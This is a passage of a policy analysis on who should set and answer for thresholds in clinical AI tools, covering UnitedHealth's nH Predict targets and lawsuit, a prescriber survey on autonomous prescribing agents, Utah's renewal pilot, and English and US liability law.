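The basic rule shows how strong the effect could be. Let *p* be the probability that a patient will come to harm if she goes home on the forecast date. Suppose that extra days bring a benefit of 9 if she needs them and waste 1 if she does not. The coordinator should then approve them when *p* is above 10%. Now add a personal cost *J*, the risk to the coordinator's job, which is the same whether or not the patient needed the days. The threshold becomes

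*p* > (1 + *J*) / 10

If *J* is 4, the coordinator approves extra days only when harm is more likely than not. If *J* is 9 or more, no patient qualifies, even if harm is certain.

### A worked example in days

Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder, had a forecast of 16.6 days. If a target of 3% applied to a stay like hers, the coordinator could depart from the forecast by about 12 hours, or by four hours if the target were 1%. Nobody can judge an elderly patient's recovery that precisely, so in practice the coordinator would have to follow the forecast.

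But the target may have applied to an average across patients. Online Journalism Awards' *Denied by AI* calls it an "overall target", which would leave more room for individual patients. Suppose a coordinator has 50 patients with an average forecast of 20 days, or 1,000 days in total. If five of them each need six extra days, the total rises by 30 days, exactly what a 3% target allows. A 1% target allows only ten, so to meet it the coordinator would have to cut a total of 20 days from other patients' forecast stays.

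Suppose nH Predict is a very good forecast that is right on average but typically eight days too long or too short for any one patient. Even then, if the coordinator ignored it and let all 50 patients leave when they were ready, their combined stay would typically miss the forecast by about 57 days and would fall within 1% of it only about one time in seven. A coordinator who met the target year after year would almost certainly be following the forecast.

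Across 10,000 patients, by contrast, most of the individual errors would cancel out. The company could meet a 1% target nearly every time without pressuring anyone, provided the forecasts were right on average. The same target can severely limit an employee's judgement when it is applied to that person's patients alone. The former case manager's account suggests that naviHealth applied it to individual employees.

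### Documents, allegations and the company's account

*Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, a lawsuit over nH Predict, began in a Minnesota federal court in November 2023. The plaintiffs' *Amended Complaint* (2024) includes the 1% target and alleges that the company disciplined and dismissed staff who departed from the forecasts. UnitedHealth responded in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed in September.

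| Claim | Evidence so far | UnitedHealth's position |
|---|---|---|
| Staff had to keep stays within 3%, later 1%, of the forecast | Internal documents that STAT obtained | Denies the paragraph alleging the 1% target |
| Staff who missed the target faced discipline or dismissal | A former case manager's account; the lawsuit's allegation | Denies it |
| nH Predict replaced doctors in refusing coverage | The lawsuit's allegation | Denies it and says physicians decide without relying on the tool |
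| The tool greatly increased refusals | The lawsuit's allegation; a Senate report found that the refusal rate rose | Denies it |

No court has decided whether these allegations are true. The denial of the target is hard to interpret because the company rejected a whole paragraph that combines the target, the motive for it and the alleged punishments.

UnitedHealth says nH Predict guides care and does not decide coverage. According to the company, the tool helps coordinators and families prepare for discharge by arranging help at home, ordering safety equipment or finding somewhere else to live. That is a sensible use of a forecast, and it does not require a target for how closely staff follow the prediction. The company also points out that Congress wanted Medicare Advantage to control costs.

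Walter's case raises some doubt about how separate the forecast and the coverage decision were. Her insurer, a naviHealth client called Security Health Plan, stopped paying on the 17th day, when her medical notes recorded that she could not dress or use the bathroom without help. Ross and Herman report that two days before the refusal, a naviHealth medical director cited the 16.6-day forecast in a written assessment arguing that she no longer qualified. A federal judge later called the insurer's decision "at best, speculative". The refusal came in 2019, before UnitedHealth owned naviHealth, and the director may have cited the forecast without relying on it.

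### Refusals and appeals

A US Senate investigation reported in October 2024 that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019, according to the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026). The figure does not isolate the software's effect, because naviHealth took over the reviews and introduced its software on the same day, 1 July 2019. The investigation also covered other tools, as UnitedHealth told the court.

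The lawsuit's best-known claim is that nH Predict has a 90% error rate. Medscape's *UHC Accused of Using AI to Skirt Doctor Orders, Deny Claims* explains that this figure comes from the share of refusals reversed on review. CBS News' *UnitedHealth uses faulty AI to deny elderly patients medically necessary coverage* reports that, according to the suit, only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. If 20 of every 10,000 patients refused care appealed and 18 won, the other 9,980 refusals would go unchecked. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the error rate among the rest could be much lower than 90%, but it is unlikely to be zero.

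Federal inspectors have firmer figures on a different decision, whether a patient may enter a nursing home at all. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* examined requests to 19 insurers in June 2024. The insurers refused 12% of requests, patients or their providers appealed 18% of those refusals, and the insurers reversed 95% of the refusals appealed. For every 1,000 requests, that means about 120 refusals, of which about 21 were reversed and 98 were never appealed. naviHealth handled half of the requests and refused 14% of those. When its refusals were appealed, insurers reversed 97% of them.

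These figures raise doubts about naviHealth's first decisions, but they do not measure nH Predict's performance. UnitedHealth says coordinators stopped using the software for admission requests in May 2023, a year before the inspectors' sample.

Appeals are also too slow to correct a bad threshold. In 2020 nH Predict forecast a 15-day stay for Dolores Millam, a UnitedHealthcare member with a broken leg, although her doctor had told her to keep her weight off it for at least six weeks. The insurer stopped paying a couple of days after the forecast date. She stayed for nearly three months and owed almost $40,000 before a judge ordered the insurer to pay in full. A manager would have seen the shorter covered stay months before the reversal.

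### What the court has ordered

In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the Lokken claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let two contract claims proceed. They concern whether UnitedHealth kept the promise in its policy documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make decisions.

The order of 9 March 2026 bears most directly on the targets. UnitedHealth had argued that coordinators' performance measures were irrelevant because coordinators cannot refuse care. The court disagreed and ordered the company to produce documents dating back to November 2017 on how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations. UnitedHealth must also disclose how nH Predict works, whether its designers meant it to replace physicians' decisions, and what savings the company expected from buying naviHealth.

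The court ordered UnitedHealth to name the members of its internal AI Review Board and hand over their reviews of nH Predict. The company does not have to produce the software's source code, data or underlying medical guidelines. The documents it hands over will not be publicly available, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*, so the public may learn little from them.

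The latest rulings are procedural. On 1 September the court allowed UnitedHealth to amend its answer and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to name their experts (US District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Scheduling Order*, 2026). The company wanted to add a defence based on the prices it files with regulators. *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) argues that members overpaid for a clinician review they did not get, and that the new defence would require evidence of what the company had told regulators. In October, HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* reported that the court had not yet decided whether the case could proceed as a class action. Humana, another large insurer that used naviHealth, faces a similar suit.

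### Whether laws that require a clinician reach the targets

Since January 2024, federal rules have required Medicare Advantage plans to judge medical necessity on the patient's individual circumstances, not on an algorithm that ignores them. A physician or another professional with relevant expertise must review a refusal before the plan issues it. In February 2024, Medicare's administrators issued guidance that a plan may use a predicted length of stay to help decide on coverage, but may not end a patient's care on the prediction alone.

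California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, SB 1120, took effect in January 2025. Under the act, only a licensed physician or another competent licensed professional may refuse, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity, and AI tools must consider the patient's own clinical circumstances. The act covers insurers that California regulates, but it would probably not help a Medicare Advantage patient, because federal law overrides most state rules on those plans.

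Medicare has applied the same idea to its own AI review pilot, WISeR, in which only licensed clinicians may recommend against payment, according to Mondaq's *WISeR Under Scrutiny* (2026).

These rules govern who makes the final decision and on what grounds, but none clearly forbids setting a target for the staff who prepare that decision. Suppose a coordinator has no spare days left under a 1% target and refers a patient to the medical director on day 17. The director, a physician, reads the notes, applies Medicare's criteria and refuses further care. The plan appears to have complied with the rules, even though a patient in the same condition with a 25-day forecast would have stayed without anyone questioning it.

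The patient on day 17 is still better off with a conscientious physician than without one. But if the physician has a similar target, or little time for each file, the legal safeguard could become a formality. A regulator would need the company's internal documents to find out whether this is happening. The contract claims in Lokken have come closer to addressing the targets than the rules have, though only after years of litigation.

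A more direct rule would forbid insurers to reward or punish reviewers for matching a forecast. It could also require insurers to report how often reviewers depart from the forecast and what happens to the patients in those cases. The federal inspectors recommended that Medicare regularly collect data on individual requests, including which contractor handled each one. Medicare's administrators did not explicitly agree or disagree with the inspectors' recommendations.

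### The case for a risk officer with no stake in the budget

These reports do not show that clinicians alone should control limits like these. naviHealth's coordinators were already clinicians, and if the reports are right, the target constrained them anyway. Licensed clinicians cannot freely use their judgement when a manager can dismiss them for it. Clinicians at the nursing home may face the opposite pressure. Ross and Herman note that nursing homes for decades made large profits by keeping patients as long as possible, and sometimes billed Medicare for unnecessary care.

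A risk officer whose pay and budget do not depend on length of stay has neither incentive. The officer can also examine what no coordinator sees, such as refusals that nobody appealed. The officer could ask outside clinicians to review 200 of these refusals, chosen at random. If they would have approved 60, the error rate would be about 30%, a far better estimate than the share of appeals that succeed. The officer could then check whether patients whose coordinators followed the forecast returned to hospital more often than similar patients whose coordinators departed from it.

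To secure this independence, the officer should report to the board, not to the executive responsible for savings, and should be able to veto any target that ties a reviewer's job or pay to a forecast. UnitedHealth has agreed to give the plaintiffs documents intended to show that it did not pay medical directors according to how many requests they approved or refused. The same protection should cover coordinators and the managers who set their targets.

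The officer should not decide how long patients stay, because someone with no budget could approve every extra day at other people's expense. Clinicians would decide that case by case, and top management would still set the budget and accept the remaining risk, as it does in England. The officer could veto only rules that stop clinicians from disagreeing with the software. If stays then cost more than planned, the insurer's managers would have to argue openly for less generous coverage, within what Medicare allows, instead of getting it through a staff target that patients never see.

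## Autonomous prescribing: who clinicians say should set the threshold, and who answers for harm

naviHealth's staff reviewed every nursing-home stay, even if targets allegedly limited how far they could depart from the forecast. An AI agent that prescribes drugs would handle some patients without any clinician looking at the case, so the review threshold determines who gets a clinician's attention at all. LaRocco, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *The Clinician's Veto*, asked 136 American prescribers who should set it.

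Their survey concerns prescribing, not allocation. Renewing one patient's prescription does not take a bed from another, so respondents did not have to weigh patients against each other. But the clinicians who review the agent's cases have limited time, so somebody has to decide which cases deserve their attention.

### How an agent decides when to hand over a case

An AI agent is software that can carry out a task with several steps, such as checking a patient's history and then issuing a prescription, with little or no supervision. It estimates its confidence in each decision, and if that confidence is below a set threshold, it sends the case to a clinician instead of acting.

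A small change to the basic rule gives the threshold. Let *q* be the probability that the agent's prescription is right, *L* the harm of a wrong one, and *c* the cost of a review, including the doctor's time and the patient's wait. If the doctor catches every error, a review is worthwhile when

(1 − *q*)*L* > *c*, or *q* < 1 − *c*/*L*

If a wrong prescription is 50 times as bad as a review, the agent should hand over every case where it is less than 98% confident. If a wrong prescription is ten times as bad, the threshold is 90%.

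The rule fails if the agent is poorly calibrated. Suppose the threshold is 98% and the agent reports 99% confidence for 900 requests, so no doctor reviews them. If the agent is calibrated, about nine of those prescriptions will be wrong. If it is right only 93% of the time when it reports 99%, about 63 will be wrong. The person who approved the threshold would see no difference between the two cases.

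A nurse who gets a sepsis alert can notice when it looks wrong. But LaRocco and colleagues explain that no clinician takes part in an autonomous agent's initial decision, so the confidence estimate alone determines whether one gets involved. They cite research showing that neural networks are often poorly calibrated and that language models tend to be overconfident. They also cite a 2021 finding that four well-known medical models already in use could not decline to answer. Most of the calibration research dates from 2017 to 2024, and newer models may do better, but a hospital would have to measure this on its own patients.

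### Uncertain cases and unfamiliar patients

An agent can have low confidence for two reasons. One is that several drugs may be defensible, with no clear evidence in favour of any of them. Statisticians call this aleatoric uncertainty, and more data would not remove it. The other is that the patient may be unlike the people in the training data, which is epistemic uncertainty. A specialist might find such a patient quite easy to treat, because the uncertainty comes from gaps in the model's training data.

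LaRocco and colleagues described both situations to the prescribers without using the technical names. About 60% said the two needed fundamentally different approaches, and 23% would have approached both the same way. What they wanted the agent to show them also changed.

| What the clinician would want to see | Several drugs are defensible | The patient is unlike the training data |
|---|---|---|
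| A summary of competing drugs, with the agent's confidence in each | 71.0% | 36.9% |
| The patient's clinical data only | 15.3% | 46.9% |

LaRocco and colleagues argue that the agent should make no recommendation when a patient is unfamiliar to it, because it has no sound basis for one and automation bias would be most harmful in those cases. The prescribers moved toward this view, but fewer than half agreed with it.

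An agent's confidence is least reliable for the kinds of patients that are rare in its training data. If it was trained mostly on data from middle-aged adults with healthy kidneys, it might still report 99% confidence in a prescription for a 90-year-old on dialysis, and a 98% threshold would allow that prescription. Whoever sets a hospital's confidence threshold may therefore need to set a second one, for how closely a patient must resemble those in the training data.

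Critics could reply that real patients often present both kinds of uncertainty at once, and that limiting the agent to a narrow range of easy tasks would be simpler. LaRocco and colleagues accept that separating the two kinds will be imperfect, but they still think an agent with the authority to prescribe needs a measure of its uncertainty for each decision that others can check afterwards.

### What the prescribers said

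When asked how much an escalation mechanism affected their willingness to permit prescribing agents, 67.4% of respondents chose the strongest answer, that they would not permit such agents without one. With sampling error, the true figure could be from about 60% to 75%.

The two-thirds who chose this answer would not necessarily accept the agents with the mechanism. The question offered no way to reject the agents outright, so a firm opponent would probably have chosen the same answer. Many respondents seem to have been opposed. Only 23.5% supported letting agents refill low-risk drugs without a clinician's sign-off for patients without complex conditions, and 14% supported it for patients with complex conditions. Support was 5% or less for new prescriptions and for refills of high-risk drugs.

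The prescribers also rated two agents against one with no escalation mechanism, on a scale where 3 meant "about the same". The calibrated agent scored 3.71 for patient safety and the uncalibrated one 2.06, so respondents thought a badly calibrated mechanism was less safe than none. They could be right, because a doctor who believes the agent hands over every difficult case may stop checking the others. But the questionnaire labelled the agents "Calibrated" and "Uncalibrated" without explaining calibration, and some respondents may have just preferred the word that sounded safer.

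Respondents chose who should have primary responsibility for setting the threshold. The options were the AI company, a regulator, the hospital or health system, an independent clinical board, the clinician who would review the case, a body of several stakeholders that included patients, or a write-in answer. No option won a majority. Regulators (with or without adjustment by clinicians), clinical boards and multi-stakeholder bodies together drew 59.5%, and AI companies drew 5.3%. The remaining 35% or so chose the hospital, the reviewing clinician or something else.

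The 59.5% combines support for bodies that would do quite different things, so it is a weaker mandate than it looks. A federal regulator might set one number for the whole country, a clinical board might set one for each specialty, and a multi-stakeholder body would give patients a say. Someone who favours clinical control could just as reasonably group the clinical boards with the reviewing clinicians. The survey is much better evidence against letting AI companies set the threshold than for any alternative.

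The survey also cannot settle whether a clinician or a risk officer should decide, because it did not offer "risk officer" as an option. A respondent who wanted one would have had to write that in or choose "hospital or health system", which could also mean the chief executive or a committee of doctors.

Most respondents came from one university-associated hospital system, and LaRocco and colleagues expect the answers to lean somewhat against AI, although 86% of respondents already used it at work. All of them were prescribers, and patients or managers might well answer differently.

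### Utah's pilot

Utah already lets software renew prescriptions. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* describes the pilot, which began in December 2025 and uses software from Doctronic. It covers about 190 common drugs for chronic conditions and excludes painkillers, ADHD drugs and injections. A patient confirms that they are in Utah, and the software reviews their prescription history and asks clinical questions. It then sends the renewal to a pharmacy for a $4 fee, or passes the case to a doctor if it is uncertain. The software may not start a patient on a new drug or change a treatment.

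State and federal laws do not technically allow AI to prescribe autonomously. According to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), Utah officials waived the requirements, and the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene.

The pilot has another threshold besides the agent's confidence. Doctors review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of drug, after which the software renews drugs in that class on its own. Even if the doctors found no dangerous renewal among the 250, the true rate could be as high as about 1.2%. In a class with 10,000 renewals a year, that rate would mean about 120 dangerous renewals. Whether 250 reviews are enough therefore depends on how dangerous a mistake with that class of drug would be, but the pilot uses the same number for every class.

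TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports the state's results for the pilot's first five months.

| What the software did | What the doctor thought | Cases per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal | Renewal was appropriate | 655 |
| Recommended renewal | More information was necessary, such as a laboratory result | 65 |
| Handed over the case | The handover was appropriate | 193 |
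| Handed over the case | The software was too cautious | 87 |

The 65 cases matter most, because no doctor would see them once the software worked alone. The 9% disagreement is not an error rate, since a doctor can want a laboratory result without having found a dangerous prescription. But 91% agreement is well below the 99.2% that Doctronic had reported to the state from its own review of 500 urgent care cases.

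Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy would like to reduce the overcaution in the long term but says it is in no hurry. The simplest way would be to lower the confidence threshold, but some patients who needed a doctor would then not get one unless the software also became better at telling the 87 cases from the 193. Michelle Mello, a Stanford health policy scholar cited by TechTarget, warns that once people have accepted such a tool, its vendor may be able to change it significantly with less scrutiny than it first received.

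The state's Medical Licensing Board says it learned of the agreement with Doctronic only after the pilot had begun. In April 2026 it asked for a suspension, arguing that a clinician must reassess the patient before a renewal. The AI office replied that the pilot was still in its first phase, in which doctors review every recommendation. *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the board still wanted the pilot halted in July, and the latest reports, from that month, describe it as still running. So a public body approved the pilot, as many of the surveyed prescribers would want, but the medical board, which has the relevant expertise, had no say beforehand.

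### Whom the prescribers would hold responsible

LaRocco and colleagues also described four cases in which an agent issued a new prescription and the patient had a serious reaction. Respondents rated how responsible the AI company, the regulator, the health system, the clinician and the patient were, from 0 to 5. The researchers compared the average rating for the three organisations with the average for the two individuals.

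| Agent's confidence | Did a clinician review the case? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Low | No | Organisations clearly more responsible |
| High | No | Organisations clearly more responsible; AI company 0.29 points higher than when confidence was low |
| Low | Yes, and agreed | Organisations more responsible, but by less |
| High | Yes, and agreed | Organisations clearly more responsible; clinician 0.16 points lower than when confidence was low |

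The average for individuals understates how responsible respondents held the clinician, because it includes the patient, whom they rated lowest in every case even though the patient had consented to the agent. If each organisation scored 3, the clinician 4 and the patient 1, the organisations would average 3 and the individuals 2.5, even though the clinician scored highest. The result therefore does not show that respondents held organisations more responsible than the clinician once a clinician had agreed with the agent.

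The last case is also odd, because an agent with high confidence would not normally hand the case over.

None of the four cases specified who had set the threshold, so the survey does not show whether respondents would hold that person responsible. LaRocco and colleagues conclude that those who bear most responsibility should also control the design. But respondents would rarely trust AI companies to set the threshold, even though they held these companies responsible for harm.

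In their written comments, the prescribers worried most that they would still be blamed. One prescriber would never want to use AI "if the clinician is held responsible at all", and another thought clinicians who took on the liability should be paid for it.

### Clinicians as "liability sinks"

Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence*, explain why that worry is reasonable. They argue that a clinician can draw liability away from everyone else, as a heat sink draws heat away from an electronic component. The clinician must accept or replace the software's recommendation, but did not build the software, may not know that it is less accurate for some ethnic groups, and cannot see how it reached its answer. Yet NHS guidance requires a professional to make the final decision and warns that this person may be legally accountable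 for it.

They compare this with self-driving modes in cars. In many Tesla collisions, Autopilot stopped controlling the car less than a second before impact, too late for the driver to react, though in Britain the driver would probably still be liable. A doctor would be in much the same position if an agent handed over a case at the last moment, with a pharmacy waiting.

The group later tested how clinicians react. In *Avoiding the AI 'Off-Switch'* (Lawton, Porter and Habli, 2025), NHS clinicians used a simulated AI tool in mock consultations with actors about starting insulin or having a caesarean. Both clinicians and patient representatives expected the clinician to be liable if something went wrong. One doctor said they would not risk their professional registration on the model's statistics.

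Liability can also give a doctor a selfish reason to agree with the software, on top of any automation bias. Lawton and colleagues note that a clinician who rejects a recommendation will have to justify that decision in court if the patient comes to harm. Toro-Tobon (2026), in *Clinician in the loop*, gives the example of a specialist who thinks a thyroid lump is a harmless cyst when an AI tool marks it as highly suspicious. Ordering a biopsy may harm the patient, but overriding the tool means writing a justification and, if the tool was right, facing a claim for a late diagnosis.

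The British public might not sympathize with clinicians when AI makes a mistake. In a King's College London survey of 2,093 adults, reported by the law firm Bevan Brittan (2026), 34% would hold the individual clinician responsible if AI missed a problem, 24% the hospital and 6% the technology company, while 20% thought responsibility should be shared.

### Whether review catches the errors

If doctors reliably caught the agent's mistakes, it would be fairer to hold them liable for the ones they missed. LaRocco and colleagues cite several studies in which clinicians deferred to wrong recommendations, including a randomised trial of automation bias by Qazi and colleagues (*NEJM AI*, 2026). The physicians in that trial had training in AI literacy, so hospitals should not assume that a training course solves the problem.

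In the mock consultations, one doctor in the caesarean scenarios said that the tool's output had put her off a decision that a panel of experts would have thought obvious, and that this would be her fault. A diabetes doctor disagreed with the tool and then lost confidence for the rest of the consultation. These accounts come from a small simulation, so they cannot show how often errors get through. Clinicians generally preferred a version of the tool that gave relevant facts and risk figures but no recommendation.

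Utah's first phase was a limited test because doctors judged each renewal on information the software had gathered, though they disagreed with the software in a fair number of cases. If the software failed to ask a patient about dizziness, the doctor would not know to ask about it. The state could test the review by having doctors interview a random sample of patients before seeing the software's answer. It could also insert requests with known problems and count how many the doctors caught.

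The result would affect the threshold. If reviewers catch only a share *s* of the agent's errors, a review is worthwhile when

(1 − *q*)*sL* > *c*, or *q* < 1 − *c*/(*sL*)

The threshold was 98% when a wrong prescription was 50 times as bad as a review. If reviewers catch only half the errors, the threshold falls to 96% and the agent should hand over fewer cases, because each review prevents half as much harm for the same effort. But more patients come to harm overall, so the hospital should first try to improve the reviews, for example by giving doctors more time. If it can't, it should consider no longer letting the agent prescribe the riskier drugs.

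LaRocco and colleagues did not test whether clinicians would still accept responsibility if they had less time than they wanted with an unfamiliar patient. Doctors reviewing an agent's difficult cases probably work under these conditions most of the time.

### A badly set threshold under English law

Suppose an English hospital uses the emergency triage tool from the European example, with the 20% cut-off that the maker chose for hospitals with short waits. Unflagged patients at this hospital wait four hours, and a man who scored 15% dies while waiting. Lawton and colleagues set out three kinds of claim, which would apply roughly as follows.

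| Claim | What the family would have to show | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence by a clinician, for which the employer pays | The clinician's care fell below an acceptable standard | The clinician may never have seen the score and did not choose the cut-off |
| Negligence by the hospital itself | The hospital was careless in adopting the cut-off, or in training or staffing | It takes more evidence, and causation is harder to prove |
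| Product liability against the maker | The software was defective when the maker supplied it | Software sold without hardware does not appear to count as a product |

Lawton and colleagues expect most patients to choose the first, because it takes the least evidence and the employer can afford to pay. But the employer is liable only if the clinician is found to be at fault, so the clinician still takes the blame even if the employer pays. The clinician can seek a contribution from the software company, but would have to prove that the company was also liable, and the contract may have excluded such a claim.

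The second claim fits a bad threshold best. The family could easily use the system's logs to prove that a 10% cut-off would have flagged the man. They would also have to prove that earlier treatment would probably have saved him, and that a reasonable hospital would not have kept the 20% cut-off when waits were four hours long. Much would depend on whether anyone had written down why the hospital used 20%. The first place to look would be the safety case that a clinical safety officer had to approve.

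If an agent acts alone, there may be no treating clinician to sue. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group chaired by a senior judge, has drafted a statement on how English law applies to AI. HSF Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement* explains the taskforce's view that an employer cannot be vicariously liable for the AI itself, because the AI is not a legal person, but can be liable for an employee who uses it negligently. A patient's lawyers would then look for an employee who had been careless earlier, and an obvious candidate would be the person who approved the threshold.

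### Plans to reform product liability

The Law Commission, which recommends changes to the law of England and Wales, wants to make the third claim easier. Its *Product liability* consultation, which runs from 8 October 2026 to 14 January 2027, provisionally proposes counting software and AI systems as products, so a patient could claim for harm from a defect without proving that the maker was careless.

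Mondaq's *Will Great Britain Follow The EU With Reform Of Product Liability Law?* lists seven principles from the proposals, and a product that failed any one of them would be defective. Two would matter for thresholds. A product would fail one if its maker could reasonably have reduced the risk without losing the product's benefits, so a court might ask why the default was 20% and not 10%. It would fail the other if the risk was avoidable and the maker did not give adequate instructions for avoiding it. The triage tool could fail this second test if its maker never told hospitals that 20% assumed a doctor would see everyone within half an hour.

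When proof is exceptionally difficult, the maker could either accept the alleged defect, with damages starting at 50%, or try to disprove a presumption that the product was defective. This would help a family that could not examine the model.

Hospitals could also become liable. Under the proposals, anyone who substantially modifies a product could be liable for it, according to Legal 500's *AI, Apps, And Algorithms* (2026). Moving a cut-off within the maker's permitted range would probably not count as a substantial modification, but a hospital that went outside the range might risk liability. As under the EU's AI Act, the hospital would be safer with an approved range in its contract.

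None of this is law yet. The Commission expects to publish its final report in late 2027, and the government does not have to follow it. The EU's member states and Northern Ireland have until 9 December 2026 to adopt a new EU directive with similar provisions, but it does not apply in Great Britain.

The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare reported to the UK's medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, in September 2026. In each group that responded to its call for evidence, between 77% and 88% thought the legal framework was insufficient or full of significant gaps, according to Mondaq's *AI In Healthcare*. Medical Protection, which defends doctors against claims, welcomed the report's recognition that clinicians could become liability sinks but was disappointed that it made no specific recommendation on product liability.

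The report did recommend that contracts between makers and healthcare providers allocate responsibilities clearly, according to Mondaq's *Regulating AI In Healthcare*. The MHRA has accepted all 44 recommendations, though Burges Salmon's *UK Regulation Of AI In Healthcare Will Move To Lifecycle Monitoring* (2026) notes that this changes no law immediately. A contract could specify who chooses the cut-off and who pays if the maker's default is unsafe. That would divide the cost between the maker and the hospital, but the patient could still sue the doctor.

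### The position in the United States

American liability law varies by state, but broadly the same three claims exist. A patient can sue a clinician for malpractice, and usually the clinician's employer too, but many hospital doctors are independent contractors, which can make it harder to hold the hospital liable this way. Many states also let patients sue a hospital for its own negligence, which would suit a case where the hospital chose a cut-off without local data. The third claim is product liability, but courts have disagreed about whether software is a product.

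For a system like Epic's sepsis alert, the hospital's freedom to choose the cut-off would probably help the vendor. Epic could argue that the hospital's choice caused the harm. The hospital might reply that the score itself was at fault, because no cut-off would have made the first version work well.

Utah's pilot raises a harder problem, because the software is meant to work without a doctor. Doctronic has bought malpractice insurance that, according to Becker's Hospital Review, holds the software to the same standard as a physician. The insurance is useful only if a patient can establish a claim, and Mello thinks the contract is unclear about how the company is accountable when a prescribing error injures someone. The state waived the rules that would have required a prescriber, so it should have made sure somebody else was clearly liable.

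### Whether the approver should be liable

Medical Protection argues that responsibility should sit with whoever can best control or reduce the risk. It has an interest in protecting its members, but the principle is a good one, and it supports making the approver of a threshold liable. Unlike a doctor on a night shift, the approver can ask for local data, demand a silent trial or refuse the cut-off. An approver who expects to answer for the decision is also more likely to read the evidence before signing.

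The approver could become the next liability sink, because any workable threshold misses some patients. In the triage example, an approver who insisted on the lower cut-off of 10% for good reasons could still face three grieving families for every 1,000 arrivals. The approver also does not control how many nurses are on duty or how long patients wait.

Fear of blame could distort the threshold as well. Missed patients sue, but staff who answer needless alerts do not. Suppose the approver adds a personal cost *J* to every miss. The basic rule becomes

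*p* > *H* / (*H* + *B* + *J*)

With *H* at 1 and *B* at 9, the right cut-off is 10%. If *J* is 10, the approver chooses 5% to feel safe, and nurses get many more alerts as a result. In the UnitedHealth example, the personal cost had the opposite effect because the alleged penalty was for giving patients too much care.

These objections are much stronger against making the approver personally liable for each bad outcome than against holding them to account for how they made the decision. The hospital can pay the damages, while the approver has to show that they saw how many patients the cut-off would miss, checked that the model was calibrated locally and considered who would answer the alerts. An approver who did this should face no penalty if a patient is still harmed, but one who signed without checking should be penalised, like a doctor who prescribed without reading the notes.

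The makers of an AI tool would still have to answer for what only they can know about it. Lawton and colleagues propose "Clinician responsibility plus", in which clinicians share liability with those who design, build and deploy the system. They also want AI companies to explain a tool's decision thresholds to the clinicians who use it. Until the law changes, they would restrict hospitals to tools that provide information without making recommendations. A score without a cut-off might qualify, but a flag prompting a nurse to move a patient up the queue probably would not, so the restriction would rule out many allocation systems.

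If the approver refuses a cut-off and management uses it anyway, the hospital should keep the refusal on file, and the managers who overruled it should answer for the result.
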